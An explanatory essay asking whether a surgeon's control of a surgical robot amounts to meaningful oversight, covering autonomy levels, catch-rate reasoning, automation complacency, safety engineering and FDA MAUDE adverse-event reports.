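# Does a Surgeon's Control of a Surgical Robot Amount to Meaningful Oversight?

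## What surgical robots do and who is in charge of them

A surgical robot is a powered, computer-controlled device that moves, holds or guides instruments during an operation. Neurosurgeons first used one, an industrial arm called the PUMA 560, in 1985, according to *SAGES tool for assessing robotic surgery systems (STARSS)* (Cha, Fuller and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of current machines by a working group of American surgeons and engineers. The da Vinci, sold by the Californian company Intuitive, has led the market for most of the time since. Intuitive (2026) counted 11,710 da Vinci systems in hospitals at the end of June 2026, 12% more than a year earlier, and reported that the number of da Vinci operations was growing at about 15% a year. In the following quarter, surgeons carried out more than 10,000 procedures a day on Intuitive's machines, according to *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026*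 (2026), a report by the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. based on the company's filings. That is roughly 3.6 million a year if the daily average includes weekends and holidays.

Every surgical robot in clinical use has a surgeon formally in charge of it, but whether that surgeon could catch its failures depends a good deal on what the robot does and where the surgeon is at the time.

### A teleoperated operation

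Most robotic surgery is teleoperated, meaning the robot copies the movements of a surgeon's hands at a console and makes no plan of its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, lists three parts of the equipment on its *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* page: a console, a bedside cart with three or four jointed arms, and a separate cart with supporting equipment such as the light source and the unit that supplies current for cutting and sealing tissue.

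A typical abdominal operation starts by hand. The team makes several small cuts, about 8 millimetres long for the common da Vinci models, passes a hollow tube through each, and inflates the abdomen with gas to make room. Staff then wheel the cart to the table and fasten its arms to the tubes, a step called docking. An assistant slides in the camera (an endoscope) and the instruments. Once this is done, the surgeon sits down at the console, usually a few metres away, looks into a viewer that shows the inside of the body in three dimensions, and takes hold of the controls.

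Sensors in the controls track the surgeon's hands, and a computer turns each hand movement into a movement of the instrument tip. Motion scaling shrinks the movement, so that at a setting of three to one, three centimetres of hand travel become one centimetre at the tip. Tremor filtering removes the natural shake of the hand, which software can easily separate out because, at around ten cycles a second, it is much faster than any deliberate motion. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) points out that both corrections serve only to bring the result closer to what the surgeon meant to do.

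The picture is good, but it covers only what the camera points at. The surgeon can't see an instrument shaft behind the camera or an arm pressing on the patient's shoulder. The sense of touch is even more limited. Cha and colleagues list the da Vinci Si, X, Xi and SP as having no haptic feedback, so the surgeon has to judge how hard an instrument is pulling from the way the tissue stretches. A rival system, the Senhance, has had such feedback since the FDA cleared it in 2017, but Intuitive added it only with the da Vinci 5, cleared in 2024. Even on the da Vinci 5, feedback depends on the instrument, and the clearance letter, which Innolitics reproduces, restricts certain heart procedures to instruments without force feedback. Intuitive also still supplies the older designs. Of the 468 da Vinci systems it placed in the second quarter of 2026, 222 were models other than the da Vinci 5.

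Other staff may see or feel what the surgeon cannot. All nine systems in the comparison by Cha and colleagues need staff away from the console. The bedside assistant changes instruments, applies suction and holds tissue aside, and is best placed to see an arm collide with something. A scrub nurse, a circulating nurse and an anaesthetist are also in the room. According to the device description that Innolitics reproduces, the arms of at least one cleared system also respond to the assistant's instructions.

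The person who commands the robot has the best view of the tissue but the worst view of the robot. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review by surgeons and engineers mostly in London, notes that moving the surgeon from the bedside to a console affects relations with the rest of the team, especially where the console is closed, as on the da Vinci. Gestures and glances no longer reach the surgeon, so teammates have to speak their warnings, and the surgeon has to heed them. The surgeon, or in some situations the anaesthetist, is still responsible for the patient's safety, according to the same review. Alarms from the robot might also alert the surgeon to problems, but Cha and colleagues looked for official documentation of how noticeable each system's alerts are and found none for any of the nine systems.

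### Robots that hold, confine or cut

In spine and brain surgery, the robot often aims the surgeon's tools. The surgeon marks a line on a scan for a screw into a vertebra or an electrode into the brain. The team then matches the robot's map to the patient's body, a step called registration. The robot's arm lines up a guide with the planned path and holds it there while the surgeon drills or inserts by hand. NeuroMate, a robot for brain surgery, plans its trajectories from high-resolution images in this way. The surgeon controls depth and force but leaves the direction to the robot.

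Some bone-cutting robots let the surgeon move the tool but limit where it can go. With ACROBOT and RIO, two systems that Ficuciello and colleagues describe, the surgeon moves a cutter mounted on a robotic arm, and the arm resists when the cutter reaches the edge of the planned region. Engineers call this limit an active constraint or a virtual fixture. Unlike tremor filtering, it can oppose a movement the surgeon consciously intends, which bears on who is in charge. The resistance prevents slips when the boundary is right, but if the boundary is wrong, the surgeon has to realise that the arm is resisting a correct movement or permitting a bad one.

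Other robots do the cutting themselves. ROBODOC, an early example, mills a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant, following a plan made from a scan and stopping only in an emergency. The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after the surgeon has drawn a treatment map. Under this arrangement, called supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a step from a plan while a surgeon watches and can stop it. There are clinical reasons to want it. Ficuciello and colleagues cite a comparison of hand rasping with robotic milling in 78 hip replacements, all planned on the same software. The robotic group had no fractures of the thigh bone during surgery, and the implants fitted better on X-ray.

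Bone suits this kind of robot because it keeps its shape. Soft tissue shifts with every breath and heartbeat, and the systems that sew or dissect it by themselves have mostly operated on animals. The best known is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which has joined pig intestine. A newer system, SRT-H, has removed gallbladders from pig tissue outside the body. Dentistry offers the clearest comparison of the two bone-cutting arrangements because both produce the same hole in the jaw. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes some robots that steady and constrain a drill in the dentist's hand and others that drill the socket to plan while the dentist supervises.

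### Levels of autonomy

Researchers grade these differences from 0 to 5 by how much of the task the robot performs by itself. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) provides the most complete count of devices on that scale. The team screened 37,981 regulatory records, found 49 distinct robots with a clearance between 2015 and 2023, and graded each by its most autonomous function.

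| Level | Division of work | Example | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon does everything, without robotic equipment | Hand-held keyhole instruments | Not counted |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement continuously; the robot steadies, scales or constrains it | da Vinci | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon chooses a task and supplies its settings; the robot runs it | AquaBeam | 4 |
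| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan for this patient, the surgeon revises or approves it, and the robot carries it out | TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants | 3 |
| 4, high-level autonomy | The robot selects the plan and, once the surgeon approves, can finish without help | None in the count; the usual illustration is a robotic trainee doing a whole operation under supervision | 0 |
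| 5, full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without approval | None; it would be a robot that needs no surgeon at all | 0 |

Besides TSolution One, there are two level 3 robots, one that performs prostate biopsies and one that harvests hair follicles. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, including all three at level 3. The count stops in December 2023, but an August 2026 review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, still relies on it and reports no level 4 or 5 device in clinical use.

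Papers disagree about the grades in the table. Ficuciello and colleagues put the da Vinci at level 0, because it decides nothing, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 1. Ficuciello and colleagues put milling bone to a plan at level 2, Lee and colleagues put it at level 3, and *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article on the future operating room, puts it at level 4. Lee and colleagues give Senhance a 2 and list automated camera control among its features, while Cha and colleagues give it a 1. The grades differ partly because a single grade has to cover a whole machine. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a 2026 review, favors grading autonomy task by task, which seems right, because a surgeon may steer the instruments while software controls the camera. The grades below are from Lee and colleagues. They are useful for sorting machines, but they record who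 moves the instrument, not whether anyone could tell that it was going wrong.

Regulators have still relied on the surgeon's authority. In a 2015 paper reproduced by FDAnews (2015), the FDA said that no robot on the market performed minimally invasive surgical tasks autonomously, and it preferred the term "robotically-assisted" devices. Lee and colleagues observe that, under this definition, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. Also in 2015, the FDA first cleared TSolution One, which cuts bone while the surgeon watches a monitor.

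### What counts as a machine failure

Patients come to harm in robotic operations for reasons that have little to do with the robot. Surgery is inherently risky, and some patients bleed, develop infections or form blood clots even when everyone and every device performed well. In other cases, the surgeon misreads the anatomy and cuts the wrong structure, and the robot copies the movement. Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery*, link adverse events largely to the surgeon's experience, awareness of the patient's particular anatomy, and speed of reaction.

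A machine failure occurs when the device departs from what the surgeon commanded or from the plan the surgeon approved. For example, an arm freezes, the picture goes black, a piece of an instrument breaks off, or a cutter runs outside its region. As a rough test, the machine failed if the same commands from the same surgeon would not have caused the harm on a properly working machine of the same model.

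Some errors are hard to attribute to either the surgeon or the system. A surgeon who snaps a suture because the console gives no sense of tension would do the same on a da Vinci Xi working exactly as designed, so this counts as surgeon error, even though the design contributed to it. Poor registration counts as a system failure because it makes the robot cut in the wrong place relative to the approved plan, even if a person matched the plan to the patient's body badly. A hospital's overall complication rate combines all of these cases, so it is a poor measure of how well surgeons oversee their robots.

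### Nominal control, meaningful oversight and the catch rate

Nominal control is formal authority over the machine, whether or not the person holding it could catch a failure. Meaningful oversight is the ability to notice a failure, understand it and act in time to prevent harm. The distinction comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not exercise meaningful control. Ficuciello and colleagues applied the idea to surgery. They consider control merely nominal when the human approves what the robot does without enough time or grounds for an informed judgment.

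They also hold that teleoperation by design easily meets the standard for meaningful control, because the surgeon directs everything and can see whether scaling and filtering produce the intended movement. This is persuasive when the robot works, but much less so when it has broken, because the surgeon may still be unable to see a damaged instrument outside the camera's view or to move an arm that has stopped responding.

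Under a stricter test, the human must notice the failure, understand it well enough to choose a response, act before the harm is done, and have an effective action available. The last condition is easy to overlook. A stop button halts a milling robot, but it does not put back bone the robot has already removed. The bedside team counts as part of "the human" if their warning reaches someone who can act on it.

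The catch rate is the share of machine failures that the human stops before they cause harm. It is meaningful only for failures that would have hurt the patient had nobody stepped in. Because each step depends on the ones before it, the rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

catch rate = P(notice) × P(understand, given notice) × P(act in time, given both) × P(action works, given all three)

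The conditions matter because the steps are not independent. A surgeon who notices late, for example, has less time left to act.

As a made-up example, suppose a surgeon succeeds at each of the four steps 90% of the time. The overall catch rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%, so the surgeon misses about one dangerous failure in three. To catch 90% overall, the surgeon would have to succeed at each step about 97.4% of the time. The overall catch rate can never be higher than the success rate at the weakest step. If surgeons notice only 30% of some kind of failure, they will catch only 30% of those failures, even if they react perfectly afterwards.

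An average over all failures can therefore mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 dangerous failures set off an alarm and the other 10 are silent, meaning that they trigger no alarm and the surgeon cannot readily see or feel them. If the team catches 95% of the failures that set off an alarm and 10% of the silent ones, it catches 86.5% overall, but 9 of the 13.5 failures it misses on average are silent.

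## Four answers to the question and where they part

Research on human control of machines in psychology, philosophy, law and engineering supports four answers for surgical robots. One is that the surgeon's control is real, because the surgeon makes every movement. Another is that it is nominal, because people are poor at catching the failures of machines that nearly always work. Some ethicists say that it depends on the task and on how much the robot does by itself. Safety engineers tend to say that patients' safety depends mainly on other things, such as fault detection, design and training. The camps overlap a good deal, and the same people sometimes give one answer for the da Vinci and another for a robot that mills bone.

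### The surgeon's control is real

A surgeon at the console of a da Vinci performs the operation and uses the robot as a tool, much as a laparoscopic (keyhole) surgeon uses long-handled instruments. Ficuciello and colleagues describe this as "hands-on supervision and real-time overriding authority" and conclude that it raises no substantive problem of responsibility. The surgeon studies the scans, plans the operation, makes the decisions and carries them out, so the robot has no plan of its own that could be a bad one. If something goes wrong, surgeons can usually step in and finish by hand, because most of what current robots do is well within human ability. Ficuciello and colleagues discuss one exception, microsurgery on tiny vessels and nerves, where the work can exceed what an unaided hand can do.

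There is also a psychological argument for real control. Some of the best support for it comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks that sceptics about human control usually cite. Bainbridge observed that people who run a process by hand notice when something they are using behaves oddly. They also form a mental picture of the current state of the process. This takes time, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. A surgeon at the console has been building such a picture since the start of the operation, and an instrument that lags behind the hand will show up where the surgeon is looking. But Bainbridge added that manual operators may be no better than anyone else at noticing changes in things they are not using. For a surgeon, these would include the outside of the robot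 and the part of an instrument behind the camera.

Supporters of robotic surgery can also point to its results. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) lists less pain, shorter hospital stays, quicker recovery and a lower risk of complications among its benefits. The results of randomised trials are more mixed. In ROLARR, a trial of 471 patients with rectal cancer (Jayne and colleagues, 2017), 33.1% of patients had complications within 30 days of robotic surgery, against 31.7% after laparoscopic surgery. Surgeons switched to open surgery in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the laparoscopic ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. REAL, a larger Chinese trial in rectal cancer (Feng and colleagues, 2022), favoured the robot, with complications that needed at least drug treatment in 16.2% of robotic patients and 23.1% of laparoscopic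 patients. In a trial that compared robotic with open removal of the prostate (Yaxley and colleagues, 2016), 4% of men had complications after the robotic operation and 9% after the open one, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

Robotic surgery therefore seems about as safe as the alternatives, and safer for some operations. This would be hard to explain if robots regularly injured patients while surgeons looked on. But it tells us very little about the catch rate, because the harm that machines cause depends on two quantities:

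share of patients harmed by machine failure = share of operations with a dangerous failure × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous failure occurs in one operation in 200. If surgeons catch 90% of these failures, the machine harms 0.05% of patients. If they catch only 10%, it harms 0.45%, a difference of 0.4 percentage points. REAL compared complications in nearly 1,200 patients, but chance could move the gap between its two groups by about 4.5 points either way, so the trial could not have detected a difference this small.

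The robot's other advantages may also hide the harm from failures that surgeons don't catch. If smaller wounds and steadier instruments prevent more complications than those failures cause, patients in the robotic group will do better overall even if their surgeons catch none of the failures. A robot that hardly ever failed would have excellent results whether or not anyone could oversee it. Good average results are a reason to use the robot, but showing that surgeons catch its failures requires evidence from operations in which it failed.

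### The control is nominal

Bainbridge's main argument, by contrast, is that automation makes people worse at the tasks it leaves them. Engineers automate a process because they regard the human operator as slow and unreliable, but they leave the operator with whatever they could not automate. In practice, this means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Engineers can add an alarm, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. They can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The problem is deeper when a computer has the job because it decides faster and more accurately than a person. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task",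 because the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade without use, especially the judgment of when and how strongly to act. An operator who has only been watching also lacks the detailed picture that comes from running the process. Yet people usually have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Automatic control can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. In the early 1980s, former manual operators monitored many automated plants, and Bainbridge worried that these plants depended on skills the next generation would never acquire. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that rely heavily on technology, reports that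 machines had become faster and more reliable but the same problems remained.

Bainbridge's paradox was that automation gives people a task that only someone actively in control could do. The argument is much stronger for a surgeon who watches a robot mill bone than for one at a da Vinci console, who is actively in control. To extend it to teleoperation, a sceptic has to show that people can steer a machine well while failing to monitor its condition.

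*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related problems. Complacency means checking a machine less often than one should, usually because it has been reliable. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. It leads people to miss problems the machine did not flag (errors of omission) and to follow its bad advice (errors of commission). Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

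Parasuraman and Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. People have limited attention and withdraw it from whatever the machine seems to be handling well. In their model, a long run without trouble makes this worse, because nothing happens to correct the habit. Complacency arises when a manual task competes with the automated one for attention. This fits a console surgeon rather well, since someone freeing a tumour from an artery has to watch the artery and has little reason to think about the robot's joints. A sceptic can therefore accept that the surgeon directs every movement and still deny that the surgeon is overseeing the machine. The weakness is that the theory grew largely out of flight simulators and laboratory tasks, in which people monitor instruments or receive automated advice. A da Vinci robot gives no advice, and its errors may appear in the movements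 the surgeon is already watching.

Sceptics also ask who benefits from the claim that a human is in control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and those who built it.

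One of Elish's main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

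The operators at Three Mile Island knew from the alarms that something was wrong, and they had working controls. But they misunderstood the fault, which is a failure at the second step of the catch rate, and their intervention made things worse. A surgeon could face the same problem if a robot displayed several error messages without a clear cause. A moral crumple zone, however, describes how people assign blame, and a surgeon who is blamed for a malfunction may or may not have been able to stop it. How much control the surgeon had must be established separately.

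Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, made a similar criticism of public policy after examining 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies pass the blame to junior staff. These people include judges who receive a risk score and social workers who receive a prediction. They are more like a surgeon approving a robot's plan than one moving its arms.

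### It depends on the task and the robot

The debate over autonomous weapons made "meaningful human control" popular before anyone had defined it in much detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it using a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Someone whose severe phobia of open spaces keeps them from going outside to help a person in the street fails the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the "process" to include the machines through which people act, and arrived at two necessary conditions for control, which they called tracking and tracing.

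Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. It depends on what the system would do if things were different, as well as on what it actually does. One image classifier, for example, seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It classified those pictures correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

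Registration errors in bone surgery have the same structure. A milling robot tracks the bone only if both of these statements are true:

- when the bone is where the robot's map puts it, the robot cuts in the planned place;
- if the bone were somewhere else, the robot would adjust its cut or stop.

A robot that cannot detect a bad registration meets only the first condition. It follows its map and cuts accurately as long as the map matches the bone. A long record of good operations could therefore make everyone too confident in it.

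Tracing means that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person might be a designer or a user, and might have made the important decision much earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink earlier. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will allow a proper response in an emergency, and designers should make that check possible.

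The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but think its use is the army's concern, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets the condition, although everyone means well. A hospital could have much the same problem if the manufacturer's engineers knew how an instrument tended to fail but the surgeon responsible for the patient did not.

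This account is useful for deciding who should know what, but it is less demanding than meaningful oversight in one respect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow the person in control to be far away in space and time. A milling robot might therefore be under meaningful human control because its designer was careful and its surgeon is well informed, even if nobody in the operating room could stop a sudden error before it did damage. The two authors also leave open how reliably a system has to respond to reasons and facts, since this depends on what people use it for.

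Ficuciello and colleagues apply the idea more directly to surgery by giving the surgeon different duties at each level of autonomy. This table uses their levels, not those of Lee and colleagues.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon has to do | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's hands, with scaling and tremor filtering | Check that the result matches the intended movement, and correct it if not | Little, since the design itself keeps the surgeon in control |
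| 1 | Guides the tool or keeps it out of certain regions | Override the robot when its correction is wrong | Boundaries that software has learned to set by itself |
| 2 | Carries out a task that the surgeon has chosen | Watch without steering, and step in promptly | Soft tissue, which moves less predictably than bone |
| 3 | Generates a strategy for the task | Understand the reasons for it, compare it with alternatives, and decide in time | Complex strategies, especially learned ones that are difficult to explain |

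The last column matters as much as the level. Ficuciello and colleagues give ROBODOC and STAR the same grade for carrying out a task, but STAR works on soft tissue and ROBODOC on bone. A surgeon watching STAR has to check more often and judge whether the robot is adapting properly to unpredicted changes.

These duties can conflict with the reasons for automating surgery. Some hope robots that join tiny blood vessels will let less experienced surgeons offer an operation that few can now perform. But if only an expert can tell when the robot is doing it badly, those surgeons may be unable to supervise it. Requiring approval could also delay urgent treatment. When an aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery) bleeds, a robot might one day stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could approve the plan. For such cases Ficuciello and colleagues suggest a new category, "restricted unconditional autonomy",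 in which the robot would perform a limited task without the surgeon's permission. In a later chapter, *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (2024), Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini again describe duties by level and discuss emergency surgery as a reason for more autonomy. So even the strongest advocates of meaningful human control in surgery accept that such control may sometimes be bad for the patient.

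Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, argue more reassuringly that human oversight will grow as robots become more autonomous, because surgeons will operate less and oversee more. Their claim that most surgical robots were already at level 3 is hard to reconcile with the count by Lee and colleagues, who found only three. The larger problem is that they define oversight as the activity of supervising. A surgeon who watches an entire operation does more supervising than one who steers the robot, but may catch fewer failures. If Bainbridge is right, surgeons will become less able to oversee robots as they are required to do more of it.

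### Safety comes mainly from elsewhere

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including machines, operators and the organisations around them. Her method for finding hazards is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that older methods looked for accidents that begin when a part breaks, whereas STPA also looks for unsafe interactions between parts that are all working correctly.

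An analyst first decides which accidents to prevent and where the system's boundaries lie, then draws a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For every command, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it when it is needed, give it when it is not, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The analyst then looks for reasons these things might happen and writes requirements to prevent them.

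Suppose an anaesthetist tilts the operating table while the robot's arms are still attached to the patient. The table, the robot, the anaesthetist and the surgeon may all be working as they should, but the patient's body moves while the instruments inside it stay still. A table and robot that move together, or a lock that holds the table still while the arms are attached, would protect the patient even if the surgeon noticed nothing. Either would therefore be a better response than telling the surgeon to be careful.

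Leveson and colleagues in Illinois tried this approach on a surgical robot in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015). They used STPA to find possible hazards in RAVEN II, an open-source teleoperated robot for research. They then built software that automatically inserted faults into different parts of its control program to measure how well the system withstood each hazard. They drew representative scenarios from real incidents in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports on suspected device problems. The work showed that engineers can deliberately look for dangerous faults before surgery. But a research robot's response to inserted faults doesn't show how often a commercial robot would detect its own faults.

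Bainbridge also supports this approach, recommending that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and arguing that a failure that develops within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. By this standard, a hospital should not rely on a surgeon to stop a cutter that can do serious damage faster than a person can react.

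A small calculation shows why it matters where the protection comes from. Let *a* be the share of dangerous failures that automatic protection stops, and *h* the share of the remaining ones that the surgeon stops:

share stopped in total = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

Suppose that in one hospital the robot stops 90% of errors and the surgeon catches 30% of the rest. Together they stop 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 93%. In a second hospital, the robot stops 30% and the surgeon catches 90% of the rest, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 93%. Patients are equally safe in both, but the surgeon contributes 3 percentage points in the first and 63 in the second. A good safety record is therefore consistent with almost any view of the surgeon's role.

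Other safeguards work before or after the operation. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2022) propose better training, clearer agreements about who is responsible for what, and a standard way of reporting adverse events. Reporting doesn't help the patient already injured, but it can lead a manufacturer to fix a fault before it harms another patient. Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to show evidence that any human oversight of it works. A medical regulator could similarly ask manufacturers to show that surgeons can catch a robot's dangerous failures. That would be demanding at present, since fewer than half of the robots that Lee and colleagues counted had any clinical test data.

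The main objection is that engineers make mistakes too. Bainbridge noted that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble in automated plants. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the idea of an irony, a solution that makes a problem worse, to the standard remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation. An automatic stop in surgery could have this effect. It may prevent an uncontrolled movement, but it can also leave instruments motionless inside a bleeding patient, and somebody then has to remove them. Fault detection can do a lot to help a surgeon notice a problem, but much less to ensure that the surgeon has a good response available.

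### Findings that would decide between them

The answer depends largely on which failures surgeons notice. If they usually spot malfunctions that set off no alarm, by seeing an instrument move strangely or the picture look wrong, that would be strong evidence that they have real control. If they notice mainly what the robot reports, the oversight comes mostly from its fault detection. If a kind of failure is discovered only after the patient has left the operating room, the surgeon's control over it is nominal, however precisely the surgeon can move the instruments.

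Noticing a malfunction helps only if the team can recover from it. Evidence that teams routinely restart a failed robot, or switch to laparoscopic or open surgery without harming the patient, would support the view that surgeons have real control. If most of the injury happens before anyone could react, the sceptics are right about those failures, and only automatic protection or a different design can remedy them. But good outcomes are evidence of control only where the malfunction would otherwise have done harm.

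Researchers could test the effect of watching instead of steering by giving the same surgeons the same simulated faults, having them steer in half the trials and supervise in the other half. If they caught far fewer faults while supervising, that would support both Bainbridge and the view that control depends on the level of autonomy. Similar results in both halves would suggest that the level of autonomy matters less than ethicists suppose. In that case, how well the surgeons did overall would show whether their control was real or nominal.

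The effect of experience is harder to interpret. Parasuraman and Manzey suggest in their review that experts stay vulnerable to complacency. If experienced surgeons caught many more machine failures than beginners, that would count against applying their theory to the console. It would also mean that only some of the surgeons who use the robot have real control. If experience makes operations faster and reduces bleeding but does not help surgeons catch more malfunctions, that would support the sceptical view.

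The surgeon's ability to finish an operation without the robot could change over time. Many senior robotic surgeons learned open or laparoscopic surgery first, so they may resemble Bainbridge's former manual operators. If surgeons who trained mostly on robots can switch to open surgery just as safely, the worry about lost skills is probably misplaced. If they can't, surgeons' control will become nominal as the older generation retires, unless hospitals pay for regular practice. That would also strengthen the case for relying on training rather than the surgeon's formal authority for safety.

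Elish's theory predicts that surgeons will be blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing. The theory would be less convincing for surgery if manufacturers and hospitals were usually held responsible for defective machines. Court decisions can help test this prediction, but they also depend on the law, the available evidence and which cases settle. A verdict against a surgeon is therefore weak evidence that the surgeon could have prevented the harm.

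The answers also differ in what they imply for AI. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. If surgeons catch failures because they steer the robot themselves, their success is little evidence that an official who approves a program's output would catch its failures. If they succeed because of clear alarms, good training and a rehearsed way to take over, designers of AI systems could try to copy those conditions. And if surgeons miss many failures even while operating the controls, people who only review an AI system's output will probably miss more.

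## Which machine failures surgeons notice

The largest public record of surgical robot failures is the FDA's MAUDE database. A failure is reported there only after somebody has noticed the fault or the injury and connected it with the robot, so the database omits failures that nobody noticed. Still, the reports show which kinds of failure occur, and how each kind works gives a fair idea of whether a surgeon at the console could see it.

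### How a failure gets into the database

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives deadlines for reporting harm from any medical device. If hospital staff suspect that a device contributed to a serious injury, such as a bowel burned by an instrument, the hospital must tell the manufacturer within ten working days. If the patient dies, the hospital must also tell the FDA. The manufacturer must report the event to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning of it, or within five working days if the event calls for urgent action to protect the public.

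A malfunction that hurts nobody is less certain to reach MAUDE. The hospital may report it but does not have to. A manufacturer that hears about it must report it only if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The malfunction therefore reaches MAUDE only if someone notices and reports it, and usually only if the company then considers it dangerous.

The FDA receives several hundred thousand device reports a year, according to its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page. Each report has a written description of the event, often with comments from the manufacturer, and a long list of fields. The fields, all described on the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* page, include the type of event, the operator of the device, the occupation of the person who first reported the problem, and the source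 from which the manufacturer heard of it.

The reports have no field for who first noticed the failure, how they noticed it, or when during the operation. The closest field is the date the hospital's medical staff became aware that the device might have contributed to the event. If that date is several days after the operation, probably nobody in the operating room had made the connection. But if it is the same day, the surgeon may have noticed at once, or a technician may have found a damaged instrument while cleaning it that evening. Only some of the written descriptions include enough detail to tell which happened.

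The FDA also warns against using the reports to calculate how often a device fails or to compare one device with another. Many events go unreported, most of the accounts are unverified, and a company can file a report without admitting that its device caused the event.

### The reports from 2000 to 2013

The most thorough published analysis is *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, by Alemzadeh, Raman, Leveson and colleagues (2016). They wrote software to search more than 2.9 million MAUDE records, posted between January 2000 and December 2013, for reports on robots used in keyhole surgery. After removing duplicates, they extracted details from the written descriptions using dictionaries of complications, instruments and malfunctions, along with rules for handling grammar and negation. They checked the output of each step by hand.

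They found 10,624 reports. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period, so there were about 0.6 reports for every 100 operations. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports. The reporters labeled 8,061 of them as malfunctions, 1,391 as injuries and 144 as deaths. The other 1,028 had the label "other" or none. The labels are not entirely reliable, since 160 of the reports filed as malfunctions or as "other" described an injury to a patient.

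The robot did not necessarily cause the injuries and deaths recorded in MAUDE. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports filed up to 2012 and found that reporters attributed 43 deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's health and 6 to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The other 27 reports contained no usable explanation. Of 410 injury reports from the same years, 254 (62%) involved a device malfunction and 29 involved a mistake by the surgeon or staff. They also cite a study of the same database by Manoucheri and colleagues, which attributed only 14% of 50 injuries and deaths in gynaecology to technical failure.

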